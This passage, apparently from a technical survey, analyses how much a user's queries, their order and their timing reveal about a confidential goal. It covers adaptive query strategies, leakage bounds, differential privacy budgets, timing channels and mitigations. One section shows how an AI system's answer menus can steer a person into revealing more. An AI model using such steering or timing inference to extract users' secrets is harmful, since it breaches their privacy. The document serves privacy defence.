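|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/16 | 2/16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.31 | 1 | 5/16 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed list of *n* thresholds divides the products into *n* + 1 groups, while an adaptive strategy with *n* thresholds can distinguish 2*ⁿ*. Telling apart 2²⁰ products, about a million, takes 20 adaptive questions or a fixed list of more than a million.

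Now suppose that the system asks about four features, such as whether the membrane is flexible and whether it conducts protons. Each feature is present in half the products, and each combination of features belongs to exactly one product. This amounts to numbering the products in binary and asking for one digit at a time. The four answers identify the product whatever the order of the questions, and the system gains nothing by waiting for a reply before it chooses the next question.

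Once the system knows that the product is in the upper half of the temperature range, questions about the seven thresholds in the lower half reveal nothing new, and a fixed list wastes queries on them. In the other case, knowing that the membrane is flexible doesn't make the other three features any less useful to ask about.

### How much adapting can gain

Boreale and Pampaloni prove a limit on the advantage of choosing questions adaptively. A fixed list of *h* × *l* entries, containing each of *h* different questions *l* times, leaks at least as much as any adaptive strategy that asks at most *l* questions chosen from those *h*.

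The proof assumes that, for a given secret, the responses are independent of one another. The observer's final belief then depends only on which responses came back to which questions, not on their order. The adaptive observer asks each question at most *l* times, whatever the responses. The long list therefore contains everything the adaptive observer would have seen, and usually more, and extra observations never reduce the leakage on average.

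If the responses contain no noise, repeating a question reveals nothing new, so a fixed list of *h* questions is enough. The membrane example shows that this limit can be exact. The tree for the adaptive strategy has one threshold at the top, then two, four and eight at the levels below. That makes 15 different questions, and a fixed list needs all 15. If the chemist's replies were sometimes wrong, the general limit would be 15 × 4, or 60.

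Boreale and Pampaloni also give a case with an even larger gap. Someone writes a secret bit on a slip of paper and puts it in one of *N* numbered envelopes. Each of the other envelopes contains a slip with the number of the right one. An adaptive observer can open any envelope and will have the bit after at most two steps. An observer who must list the envelopes to open in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

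They nevertheless conclude that there is "no dramatic difference" between the two kinds of attacker for systems with a moderate number of possible queries, because an analyst can study the much simpler fixed lists and multiply the result. Their main example supports this. An attacker wants to know which row in a table of ten unnamed hospital patients belongs to a certain man, and can ask a source for his ZIP code, age or discharge date. The source adds −1, 0 or 1 to the age at random. With two questions, the best adaptive strategy is to ask for the age, then for the discharge date if the reply is 68 and for the ZIP code otherwise. This leaks about 2.40 bits, compared with 2.38 bits for always asking for the ZIP code and the age.

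This reassurance does not apply to an AI system that questions a person, because the system can ask anything that fits in a message. With billions of possible questions, a limit of "at most *h* times longer" allows almost any advantage, and the envelope example shows that such advantages exist.

The advantage of adaptive strategies disappears in the long run. No strategy can separate secrets whose rows are identical in every available query's channel table. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that cycling through all the queries forever in a fixed order separates every other pair. Adaptive and fixed strategies therefore have the same maximum leakage, which is what the observer would gain from learning which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one. The result holds for any measure of uncertainty that is continuous and concave (a mixture of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the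 two are on average), including Shannon entropy and the probability of a wrong guess.

### Finding the best strategy

A good question may be valuable for its own answer or for the questions it makes possible. Boreale and Pampaloni express this trade-off as a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning a series of decisions. Let *V*ₗ(*p*) be the most that an observer with belief *p* can learn on average from *l* more queries. Then

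$$V_l(p)=\max_a\Big\{I_a(p)+\sum_y p_a(y)\,V_{l-1}(p^{ay})\Big\}$$

Here *I*ₐ(*p*) is the immediate leakage of query *a*, *p*ₐ(*y*) is the probability of response *y*, and *p*^{ay} is the belief after that response. The value is zero when no queries are left. One solves the equation backwards by finding the best last query for every belief the observer might hold at that point, then the best query before it, and so on.

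With 16 membranes and four questions, starting at the middle threshold leaks 1 bit and leaves eight membranes whichever way the chemist replies. Three more questions can separate those eight, so the total is 4 bits. Starting with the threshold after the fourth membrane leaks only 0.81 bits. The three remaining questions are then more than enough if the membrane is among the lower four, but too few to separate the upper twelve, so the total averages 3.5 bits.

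Working backwards takes much less computation than listing every possible tree, as Köpf and Basin's exact method does. For these 16 products, the formula for the amount of computation contains the factor 15¹⁶, or about 7 billion billion, for the exact method and 30⁵, or about 24 million, for backward induction. Both factors grow at least exponentially with the number of questions. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a set of lecture slides by Bultan (2021), describes Köpf and Basin's greedy alternative. The computation this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but its result is an approximation that can understate the leakage, because a greedy attacker may do worse than the best one.

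Even a single step can be intractable if the number of possible queries is huge. Boreale and Pampaloni prove this for systems that accept exponentially many queries but have a short description, such as a circuit. Given any logical formula with true-or-false variables, they build a system that holds one secret bit and accepts any assignment of values to the variables as a query. The system returns the secret bit if the assignment makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. Some query therefore leaks the secret exactly when the formula can be made true. Deciding whether it can is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

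So an auditor may be unable to tell whether any query leaks information. An attacker has the same difficulty but needs to find only one leaking query, while the auditor has to rule out a leak in every query.

### Small leaks from every question

The digit-by-digit case also shows why limiting the leakage from each query does not by itself protect a secret. *Games for Security under Adaptive Adversaries* (Antonopoulos and Terauchi, 2019) describes a program that returns one digit of a binary secret, at a position the attacker chooses. The program has only two possible outputs, so each query leaks at most 1 bit, however long the secret is. An attacker can still learn all of a 128-digit secret in 128 queries by asking for each digit in turn.

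They compare this with a correct login program, which reveals only whether a guess matches the password. This program also has two possible outputs and a maximal leakage of 1 bit per query, but an attacker may need 2¹²⁸ − 1 guesses to find a random 128-bit password. A limit of 1 bit per query therefore applies both to a system whose secret can be found almost at once and to one whose secret could take longer than the age of the universe to guess.

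Antonopoulos and Terauchi define a system as secure if no attacker with a given number of queries can name the secret with more than a given probability, where both the number and the probability may depend on the secret's length. They prove that this definition is equivalent to a game between an attacker, who chooses the queries, and a defender, who chooses the responses. The defender may keep changing her secret as long as it fits every response she has given. In the membrane example, she can answer each question so that at least half of the remaining products stay possible. Three questions then leave at least two products, so no strategy is certain to succeed with fewer than four questions.

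The additive bound also implies a minimum number of queries. Fixed threshold questions fall well short of their bound, which would allow the system to finish in four queries. Adaptive threshold questions and questions about single features reach the bound exactly. An observer who chooses questions well may therefore learn as much as the bound allows.

Login guesses also show that a query's leakage can change during a conversation. If the system asks the chemist whether she is making one particular product out of the 16, her reply leaks 0.337 bits of mutual information on average. After 14 wrong guesses, only two products remain, and the same kind of question leaks a full bit. A measurement taken only at the start would underestimate this later leakage by a factor of about three.

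### When the answers steer the chemist

In most conversations with an AI system, the person asks and the system answers. Let *Qᵢ* be the chemist's *i*th query, *Aᵢ* the system's answer to it, and *T*ᵢ₋₁ the transcript up to the answer before. The chain rule splits the leakage of the whole conversation into what her queries add and what the answers add:

$$I(X;Q_1,A_1,\dots,Q_n,A_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X;Q_i\mid T_{i-1})+\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X;A_i\mid T_{i-1},Q_i)$$

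If the system bases its answers only on the transcript, every term in the second sum is zero. The system computes *Aᵢ* from text that the observer has already seen, perhaps with random choices unrelated to the membrane. Knowing the chemist's goal would not help someone who had read the transcript predict the answer, so the observer learns nothing new about the goal from the answer.

This argument fails if the system uses other information. For example, it may have access to her account records and mention her employer's desalination plant. An outsider who reads only the conversation would then learn something from the answer itself.

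An answer that adds no leakage itself can still make the next query more revealing. Suppose, as before, that the chemist has two possible goals and that her next query would normally carry a cue that is right with probability 0.6. If the system ends its answer by offering more detail on either heat resistance or salt resistance, she takes the offer that suits her membrane with probability 0.9. With the goals still equally likely, her next query then leaks 0.531 bits instead of 0.029, about 18 times as much. All of that information comes from her choice, but she would not have made the choice without the offer.

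Boreale and Pampaloni's trees describe this situation if we swap the roles, so that the system's possible answers become the observer's actions and the chemist's next queries become the responses. An observer who controls the answers can steer her towards revealing follow-ups, and the Bellman equation identifies the best answer to give. The calculation does not depend on the system's motive, so a menu offered only to be helpful leaks as much as the same menu offered as a probe.

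The equation still holds, but the tables must describe her behaviour after the whole conversation so far, because people do not respond independently each time. The theorem about longer fixed lists is harder to extend, because its proof works only if the order of responses does not matter.

A limit on each query must therefore hold after every history, including histories with unusually revealing answers. Suppose a provider tests the chemist's queries only after neutral answers and certifies that each leaks at most 0.029 bits. The provider's additive bound for nine queries is 0.261 bits, but the one query that follows the menu leaks twice that.

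If the limit holds after every history, the additive bounds hold without assuming independence. For mutual information, each term in the first sum is an average over transcripts, so if each query leaks at most *b* bits after any transcript, *n* queries leak at most *nb* bits. The limit must hold for every belief the observer might have reached before the query, because mutual information depends on the prior.

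Maximal leakage avoids that complication. Suppose that, after every history, the maximal leakage of query *i* is at most *ℓᵢ*. To bound the leakage of the whole stream, we take each complete query sequence's largest probability over all goals and add these up. For any given history, the last query multiplies the sum by at most 2^{ℓₙ}. Taking this factor out and repeating the step for each earlier query bounds the sum by the product of all the factors, whose logarithm is *ℓ*₁ + … + *ℓₙ*.

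This version also gives the correct total for the chemist's two coin-toss messages, because the second message leaks 1 bit no matter which property came first in the first message.

### The worst case for two goals

The additive bound keeps growing after the secret has run out. Issa and Wagner, in *An Adaptive Composition Theorem for Maximal Leakage for Binary Inputs* (2022), prove a better bound for secrets with two possible values. If the maximal leakage of query *i* is at most *ℓᵢ* bits after every history, with each *ℓᵢ* between 0 and 1, then

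$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\le\log_2\Big(2-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(2-2^{\ell_i}\big)\Big)$$

The chemist's 0.6 cue has a maximal leakage of log₂ 1.2, so each factor in the product is 0.8. For nine queries, the product is 0.8⁹, or 0.134, so the ceiling is log₂ 1.866, or 0.900 bits.

The proof compares every query with an erasure channel, which either reveals the secret or returns a blank. For two goals, maximal leakage depends only on the overlap between the two rows of the channel table. This overlap is the sum, over all observations, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The chemist's rows are 0.6 and 0.4 for one goal and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, so their overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. An erasure channel that returns a blank 80 percent of the time has the same overlap, so it has the same maximal leakage.

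Anyone with the output of that erasure channel can imitate the chemist's cue without knowing anything else about her goal. If the output is blank, they toss a fair coin to choose heat or salt. If it reveals the goal, they name the matching property. The imitated cue is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as the real cue. Issa and Wagner show that the same construction works for any query whose rows overlap at least as much as the erasure channel's. Since processing an observation never increases what it leaks, the erasure channel leaks at least as much as any query it can imitate.

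For a whole conversation, the proof uses a list of independent erasure outputs, one for each query. The imitator produces the first query from the first output, looks up how the chemist would behave after that query, produces the second from the second output, and so on. Each step is possible because the limit holds after every history. The list therefore leaks at least as much as any adaptive conversation within the limits, and its leakage is easy to calculate. The goal stays hidden only if every output is blank, which for nine of the chemist's queries has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent.

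Under these limits, a fixed list of independent queries therefore leaks the most. Adapting the queries can bring an observer closer to that maximum but not past it. A person who states her purpose outright in one query out of five, at random, and reveals nothing in the rest has the same maximal leakage per query as a person whose every query carries the 0.6 cue.

| Queries | True maximal leakage, 0.6 cue | Issa and Wagner's ceiling | Sum over single queries |
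|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.573 | 0.789 |
| 9 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 2.367 |
| 25 | 0.759 | 0.997 | 6.576 |

The ceiling never exceeds 1 bit, so it clearly improves on the sum, but it is still far above the chemist's true leakage. After nine queries, an observer could be right 93 percent of the time under this ceiling, while the real figure is 73 percent. No calculation based on maximal leakage alone can close this gap, because the person who occasionally names her purpose reaches the ceiling.

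The two people also approach full disclosure at very different speeds. Issa and Wagner prove that, among all queries with the same maximal leakage and two possible secrets, the erasure channel has the highest Chernoff information (the measure that sets the speed of saturation) and the symmetric cue has the lowest. If the rows overlap by 1 − *α*, the two values are

$$C_{\max}=-\log_2(1-\alpha),\qquad C_{\min}=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\alpha^2)$$

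With *α* = 0.2, these are 0.322 and 0.0294 bits, a factor of about 11 apart. In a long stream, the observer's remaining uncertainty halves about every three queries in the erasure case and about every 34 with the chemist's cue. The gap is wider for weaker cues. At *α* = 0.1, where the cue is right 55 percent of the time, the factor is 21. Mutual information does separate the two cases from the first query. With equally likely goals, one erasure query leaks 0.2 bits and one symmetric cue leaks 0.029.

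### More than two goals

Issa and Wagner state their theorem only for two values. The obstacle to extending it is that, with three goals, maximal leakage no longer determines the overlap. For example, a query that perfectly separates desalination from fuel cells and electrolysers, but does not distinguish between those two, has a maximal leakage of 1 bit. A three-goal erasure channel with the same maximal leakage returns a blank half the time. Nobody could use a blank to imitate a query that always identifies desalination correctly, so the erasure channel is no longer the worst case at equal maximal leakage.

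Their method of imitation, however, works for any number of goals if one limits the overlap directly. The overlap is now the sum, over all observations, of the smallest probability under any goal. If it is at least *αᵢ* for query *i* after every history, then the same construction gives a ceiling for *M* goals:

$$\mathcal{L}(X\to Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\le\log_2\Big(M-(M-1)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\Big)$$

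For 16 products and an overlap of 0.8, the ceiling after nine queries is 3.81 bits out of a possible 4. The condition is hard to meet, though. A truthful reply to a threshold question always rules out some of the products, so its overlap is zero, and a single such reply raises the ceiling to the full 4 bits.

For short streams, sometimes no general bound can be tighter than the sum of the per-query limits. With 16 products and a limit of 1 bit per query, both the adaptive thresholds and the feature questions leak exactly 1 bit with each of the first four queries, so any theorem that uses only the 1-bit limit must allow for that much leakage.

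### Budgets from differential privacy

Differential privacy places a stricter limit on each query. For the chemist's own messages, it requires that no message be more than *e^ε* times as probable under one goal as under another, where *ε* is the privacy loss. The largest such ratio for her 0.6 cue is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so its privacy loss is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Basic composition adds the losses, which is valid even for adaptive conversations. To compare a transcript's probability under the two goals, write each probability as a product with one factor for each message and take the ratio. The system's answers are equally probable under either goal, given what came before, so their factors cancel. Each of the chemist's queries contributes at most *e^ε*, provided that the limit holds after every history. Nine queries can therefore multiply the odds by at most 1.5⁹, or about 38, so an observer who began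 with even odds can end up at most 97.5 percent sure. Unlike the leakage measures, this limit applies to every conversation, not only to the average. With the chemist's cue, an observer reaches the limit only if all nine cues agree, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

The average chance of a correct guess has a much lower upper bound, and the proof resembles Issa and Wagner's. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rows of any query whose ratios never exceed 1.5. One can imitate the query from the symmetric 0.6 cue by drawing from the distribution 3*p*₁ − 2*p*₂ when the cue points to the first goal and from 3*p*₂ − 2*p*₁ when it points to the second. Because the ratios never exceed 1.5, neither distribution contains a negative probability. A list of nine symmetric cues can therefore imitate any adaptive conversation of nine such queries. If the two goals are equally likely, an observer guesses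 correctly at most 73.3 percent of the time, which is the chemist's true figure.

Issa and Wagner point out this parallel, citing Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, who found that a fixed mechanism is also the worst case for differential privacy with adaptive queries. The worst cases are very different, however. Differential privacy excludes the erasure channel, because a message that names the purpose outright would be impossible under another goal and so has an infinite privacy loss. Differential privacy therefore gives a tighter ceiling from the same cue, but it is harder to satisfy. One query that contains the words "our desalination plant" breaks the limit, whatever the other queries look like.

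For long streams, the sum of the losses is too pessimistic, because some cues point one way and some the other. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) proved what researchers now call advanced composition. It allows a small probability *δ* that the guarantee fails and gives a total loss for *n* queries of

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)}+n\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

The first part grows with the square root of *n*, like the random variation in the number of heads in *n* coin tosses. The second part is roughly *nε*², which grows in proportion to *n* but is small for weak cues. If the chemist's software disguises her queries so well that each cue is right only 51 percent of the time, the loss per query is 0.04. A thousand queries then have a total loss of 40 by simple addition but only 8.3 by the advanced formula, with *δ* at one in a million. For nine queries with the 0.6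 cue, the advanced formula doesn't help, because even with *δ* at 5 percent it gives 4.8, more than the simple sum of 3.65.

Both theorems let each query depend on earlier answers, but their standard forms assume that the privacy loss allowed for each query is fixed beforehand. The chemist might want to allow a larger loss for a question that an unexpected answer has made important. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan, 2016) studies what happens when a person chooses the losses and the number of queries as the queries proceed.

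A filter enforces a total budget set at the start and stops the conversation before a query that would exceed it. With simple addition, it only has to keep a running sum. Given a budget of 2, the chemist could send four queries with the 0.6 cue, for a total of 1.62. The filter would refuse a fifth of the same strength but allow one with a cue of 0.59, which would add 0.36. This is safe because the losses add up to at most 2 along every possible transcript, so the ratio for every transcript stays within *e*².

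An odometer reports an upper limit on the loss so far instead of enforcing a budget, and that limit must be valid whenever the person checks it. With simple addition, the running sum works as both a filter and an odometer. For advanced composition, Rogers and colleagues found filters that match the formula up to constant factors, but proved that any odometer must sometimes do slightly worse. This is because a fluctuating total is more likely to exceed a given limit at some point during a long conversation than at one moment chosen beforehand.

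To run either device, the chemist's software needs the loss of her next query, given the conversation so far. It can calculate this loss if it adds the noise itself. If she types her questions unaided, it would have to estimate how she would have phrased them if she had had a different membrane in mind.

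## Proofs about the order and timing of queries

An observer sees more than the text of the chemist's queries. They arrive in a certain order and at certain times, and both may depend on her goal. Let *C* be the collection of queries without their order or times, like a shuffled pile of cards. Let *O* be the order and *T* the sending times. The chain rule then splits the leakage of the whole stream into three terms:

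$$I(X;C,O,T)=I(X;C)+I(X;O\mid C)+I(X;T\mid C,O)$$

The first term is what the shuffled pile reveals. The second is what the order adds for an observer who has the pile, and the third is what the times add for an observer who also has the order.

The total leakage is the same however it is split between order and timing, but the share assigned to each depends partly on which is counted first. Exact times determine the order, so the order adds nothing once the times are counted. A provider that deletes the message numbers from its records but keeps the exact times therefore hides nothing.

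A privacy budget that covers only contents does not limit leakage from order and timing. In *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) study programs whose output and running time together satisfy differential privacy, so one budget covers both.

### When the order matters

The order of the queries adds nothing to the leakage if the chemist keeps repeating one kind of query with fresh randomness, because only the counts of the cues matter. The order also adds nothing if her software randomly shuffles Monday's list before sending it. Shuffling works only for queries fixed in advance, because she can't send a follow-up until she has the answer that prompted it.

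The order can matter a great deal when the steps of a plan follow from one another. Suppose both of the chemist's possible projects require the same two identically worded questions, one about heat and one about salt. For a fuel cell, she usually looks for a polymer that survives heat, then checks that salt does not damage it. For desalination, she usually starts with salt, then checks that the polymer survives cleaning with hot water.

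| Goal | Heat, then salt | Salt, then heat |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cell | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Desalination | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The pile contains the same two questions whatever her goal, so its contents leak nothing about the goal. If her possible goals are equally likely, the order of the questions leaks 0.531 bits. If she never departed from the usual sequence for her goal, the order would reveal the goal completely.

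This happens only if the sequence differs between the goals. If both projects forced her to ask about heat first, the observer could predict the order without knowing the goal and would learn nothing from it.

The order can't leak more than the observer's uncertainty about it, which is greatest when every order is equally likely. Since *n* distinct queries have *n*! possible orders,

$$I(X;O\mid C)\le\log_2 n!$$

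Ten distinct queries have 3,628,800 possible orders, so their order can leak at most 21.8 bits. For *n* distinct queries, learning the order as well as the contents raises the chance of a correct guess by at most a factor of *n*!.

The order of queries could leak 21.8 bits only if there were at least 3.6 million possible goals, each with its own fixed order. The chemist has two goals, so the order of her queries can leak at most 1 bit. The maximum is also lower if some queries are identical. Five copies of one question and five of another have only 252 distinguishable orders, or 8.0 bits. Ten different questions also have only 252 possible orders if they form two sets of five and she always asks the questions within each set in the same sequence, because only how she interleaves the sets can vary.

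The ceiling becomes very loose for long streams. It is about 525 bits for 100 distinct queries, or 5.2 bits per query, compared with 2.2 bits per query for ten queries.

### Delays as a further channel

The same argument applies to timing. If an observer can distinguish *k* different delays before each query, each delay adds at most log₂ *k* bits, and the delays before *n* queries add at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. An hour contains 3,600 one-second slots, so an observer with a one-second clock learns at most 11.8 bits from the timing of a query that the chemist sends within the hour.

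Her real delays would reveal far less. To leak 11.8 bits, she would have to choose the exact second according to her goal, have thousands of possible goals, and use every second of the hour equally often. Most of the variation in a person's delays comes from typing, interruptions and the network. Knowing her goal would not remove that variation, so it does not add to the leakage.

Suppose she sends her next query within a minute 60 percent of the time if she is working on fuel cells and 40 percent of the time if she is working on desalination. If the goal has no other effect on the delay, the time leaks 0.029 bits, the same as one mention of heat or salt. A more accurate clock would not change this figure, but it would raise the ceiling, which is 21.8 bits for one-millisecond slots.

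The observer also needs something to compare a delay with. In *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, Rakotonirina and Köpf compare an attacker who knows absolute running times with one who can only compare the times for different inputs. If a program's time depends only on the number of ones in its key, the first attacker learns that number and the second learns nothing, because every input takes equally long. If the time depends on how many digits of the input differ from the key, both attackers can recover the whole key.

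Similarly, a goal that makes the chemist a minute slower on every question would not change the differences between her delays, so an observer who did not know her usual pace would miss it. Observers would notice a goal that slows her down only on questions about salt, whether or not they knew her usual pace.

### Sending bits through a queue

Messages on a network often wait in a queue, which obscures when they were sent. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated how much information the timing of messages can still carry. In their model, a sender chooses when each message joins a queue for a single server. The server handles messages in order of arrival, and their service times are random and independent, with an average of 1/*μ* seconds. The receiver sees only when each message leaves, which is its arrival time plus its wait and service time.

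The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a code that assigns a list of arrival times to each possible message. The capacity is the highest rate at which they can communicate with as few errors as they like. It is lowest when service times are exponentially distributed, meaning that the expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long the service has already taken. The capacity is then 1/*e* nats (about 0.53 bits) per average service time. If the average is one second, timing alone can carry about 1,900 bits an hour.

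If messages leave the exponential server at an average rate of *λ* per second, the capacity is

$$C(\lambda)=\lambda\log_2\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\ \text{bits per second}$$

The maximum is at *λ* = *μ*/*e*, when the server is busy about 37 percent of the time and each message carries 1.44 bits. A slower sender conveys fewer bits per second but more per message. With an average service time of one second and one message an hour, each message can carry 11.8 bits, the same as the upper limit for one-second slots.

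The chemist is not trying to signal anything, so she would leak much less. The capacity still limits what an observer beyond the queue can learn about her goal from her timing, because the departure times can't reveal more about her goal than they do about when she sent her queries. It does not limit what an observer can learn by seeing the queries before they join the queue.

A sender may time her next query based on when the last answer came back. Such feedback doesn't increase the capacity of an exponential server, but *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) proves that it can for other servers, such as one whose service times are spread evenly between zero and one second. *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2006) shows that two senders who cooperate through one exponential server can't send more information in total than one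 sender could alone.

There is also a tradeoff between timing and contents, because sending messages faster leaves less room to vary their times. If each message carries *c* bits of content, the combined capacity is the largest value of *C*(*λ*) + *λc* over all rates below *μ*. With *c* = 1, this is 1.06 bits per average service time, less than the 1.53 bits from adding the separate maximums of 1 for contents and 0.53 for timing. Once each message carries more than 1.44 bits of content, the best strategy is to send as fast as the server allows, and timing adds nothing.

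Adding random delay as a defence slows the leak but does not stop it. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú show that a sender can achieve the exponential server's rate through any server with the same average service time, provided that the server's behaviour is statistically stable. If the server adds delays that make its average service time ten times longer, the sender can still achieve a tenth of that rate.

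### Rounding times and releasing on a schedule

A better defence reduces the number of timing patterns the observer can see. Rounding, also called bucketing, holds each message until the next of a few fixed times. With *k* classes of delay, *n* queries leak at most *n* log₂ *k* bits through their timing. If all the delays come from the same channel, only the number of delays in each class matters, so the limit grows with the logarithm of *n*.

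*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) instead proposes releasing outputs on a predicted schedule. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) extends the method to services that answer requests. A device predicts how long each answer will take and releases it at the predicted time, even if it is ready earlier. As long as no answer is late, the observer learns nothing from the times beyond the number of answers. If one is late, the device switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the predicted time.

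Doubling keeps the number of late answers small. If predictions start at one second and no answer takes longer than *T* seconds, the device needs to double them only about log₂ *T* times. One can describe everything the observer sees by stating at which request each change of schedule occurred. For *n* requests of a single type, this limits the leakage to

$$\log_2(n+1)\times\big(\log_2(T+1)+1\big)$$

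The chemist's software could treat her outgoing queries in the same way, by holding finished queries until a scheduled time. If she never needs more than an hour to write one, the limits in bits are:

| Queries | One-second slots | Two classes | Two classes, same channel each time | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,181 | 100 | 6.7 | 85 |
| 200 | 2,363 | 200 | 7.7 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 11,814 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 128 |

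The schedule's limit holds even if the distribution of her delays changes, which makes it more useful for a person. The disadvantage is the waiting, because after a few late queries the intervals may be much longer than she needs.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a web page that required 49 requests. When they sorted the requests into seven types and predicted each type separately, the page took about 30 percent longer to load, and the leakage limit was 850 bits over 100,000 requests. With two types, the limit was lower, but the page took almost three times as long to load as without the device.

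### When rounding fails

Rounding limits what each running time reveals, but an attacker who controls the inputs can combine the times. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* that rounding to only two classes of running time can still fail to protect a secret. In one example, each query reveals a digit of the attacker's choice from a binary secret, as in the program described earlier, but through the running time. A list of queries prepared in advance recovers the whole secret.

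Another example does depend on choosing queries adaptively. A program counts down from a secret number and then from a number supplied by the attacker, so its running time is the sum of the two. An attacker who can measure that time exactly learns the secret from one query by subtracting the number they supplied.

Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 16, each step takes one second, and the system releases results only after 16 or 32 seconds. If the attacker supplies 8, a result after 16 seconds means the secret is at most 8, and a result after 32 seconds means it is larger. Other inputs test other thresholds, so the attacker can use the threshold search from the 16-membrane example to find the secret in four queries instead of the 15 that a fixed list would need.

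A conversation can have the same structure. The chemist's reply time is the time she spends reading, which depends on the length of the system's answer, plus the time she spends thinking, which may depend on her goal. Even if her software reports only which of two ranges the total falls in, the system could work out how long she thinks by varying the length of its answers. Random variation in her reply times would not prevent this, but the system would have to repeat each step.

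Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that rounding does help if the time depends on the secret but not on the attacker's input. In their example, the program would round the time for the secret countdown before starting on the attacker's number. The chemist's software could also start its clock when she finishes reading. If an attacker who sees no times succeeds with probability at most *ε*, their theorem limits an attacker who sees *k* classes to a probability of 1 − 1/*k* + *ε*. The bound holds because at least one class contains 1/*k* or more of the secrets, and the times reveal nothing within that class.

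For two classes, this guarantee is just over one half, however small *ε* is, but a simple argument gives a much better guarantee. With *k* classes, an attacker who can't see the times could guess the class, be right with probability 1/*k*, and then carry out the same attack. Seeing the class therefore multiplies the chance of success by at most *k*. If *ε* is one in a million and there are two classes, the chance of success is at most two in a million.

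Rounding can also work when the attacker influences the running time. A badly written login program compares a guess with the password digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch. Its running time reveals how many leading digits are correct, so an attacker can find a 128-digit binary password in at most 128 guesses. If the program rounds its time to one of two values, the time changes only when the first 64 digits are all correct. The attacker has to guess each half of the password as a whole, which takes up to about 2⁶⁵ guesses.

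### Mixing several people's queries

If the chemist shares an account with a colleague, the observer sees their queries interleaved in a single stream. Kawamoto and Given-Wilson prove in *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* that interleaving hides nothing from an observer who sees every step if each mixed stream could have come from only one pair of original streams. For example, a colleague who asks only about adhesives doesn't help hide the chemist's queries, because the observer can tell whose queries are whose.

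Mixing queries from different people reduces leakage when the queries look alike. Suppose the chemist and her colleague each have two equally likely goals, and each sends one query that reveals the sender's goal. If the observer knows who sent each query, the queries leak 2 bits in total. If the queries arrive in random order without names, the observer learns only how many are about heat, and the total falls to 1.5 bits. The leakage about the chemist's own goal falls from 1 bit to 0.5.

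Kawamoto and Given-Wilson calculate this effect for five voters casting yes-or-no votes through servers that mix the ballots. If the servers keep the ballots in a known order, the observer learns all 5 bits. Servers that output whole batches in random order reduce the min-entropy leakage to 3.43 bits, and servers that interleave single ballots reduce it to 2.90. One server handling all five ballots can reduce it to 2.585 bits at best. This equals log₂ 6, because the observer still sees how many people voted yes, and there are six possible totals. The total reveals only 0.17 bits of mutual information about any one voter.

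Interleaving can lower the leakage. In another of their examples, two programs each hold a secret bit. The first prints either its true bit at once or the opposite bit after a pause, with equal probability. The second prints either the opposite bit at once or its true bit after a pause. If the programs run one after the other, an observer who notices pauses learns both secrets, and the leakage is 1.926 bits under the example's prior. If a scheduler chooses at random which program takes the next step, the observer can't always tell which one paused, and the leakage falls to 1.695 bits.

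For an observer who can't detect pauses, the effect is the opposite. When the programs run one after the other, their outputs look like coin tosses and leak nothing. When the scheduler mixes them, a program that pauses tends to print later, so the order of the outputs suggests which one paused, and 0.215 bits leak. So hiding the exact times of a shared account's queries may not be enough if their order still shows who took longer to think.

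Sharing a queue also lets strangers observe the chemist's timing. Gong and Kiyavash (2014), in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, analyse an attacker who sends jobs to the same server as another user and measures only his own delays. Every job takes one time slot. If the server handles jobs in order of arrival, the attacker can work out from each delay how many jobs were ahead of his. A user who sends a job in half of all slots, at random, then reveals 75 percent of the information in her arrival pattern, and the share approaches 100 percent for a user who rarely sends jobs.

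If the server instead always serves whoever has more jobs waiting, the attacker learns the other user's entire arrival pattern by keeping exactly one job of his own in the queue, because that job waits an extra slot whenever the other user sends one. Giving each user fixed time slots removes the leak, but some slots go unused while other jobs wait. Gong and Kiyavash prove that any server that follows a deterministic rule and never stands idle while a job is waiting reveals at least half of the arrival pattern of a user who seldom sends anything.

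## Experiments that link one user's prompts

Most of the proofs above assume a known channel table. Nobody has such a table for free text, but researchers can calculate one if a person's software disguises the numbers in a prompt by a known method. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for small firms that repeatedly ask a language model about the same confidential prices. The researchers measured how often a provider could recover the true numbers and proved why some disguises fail over a long series of queries.

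### Firms with confidential prices

A bakery that asks how to price a wholesale order has to include its prices and costs in the prompt. These can be trade secrets, and removing names and addresses does not hide them, so some software changes the numbers before the prompt leaves the firm. Developers usually test this method on one prompt at a time, but the provider sees everything a firm sends from its account.

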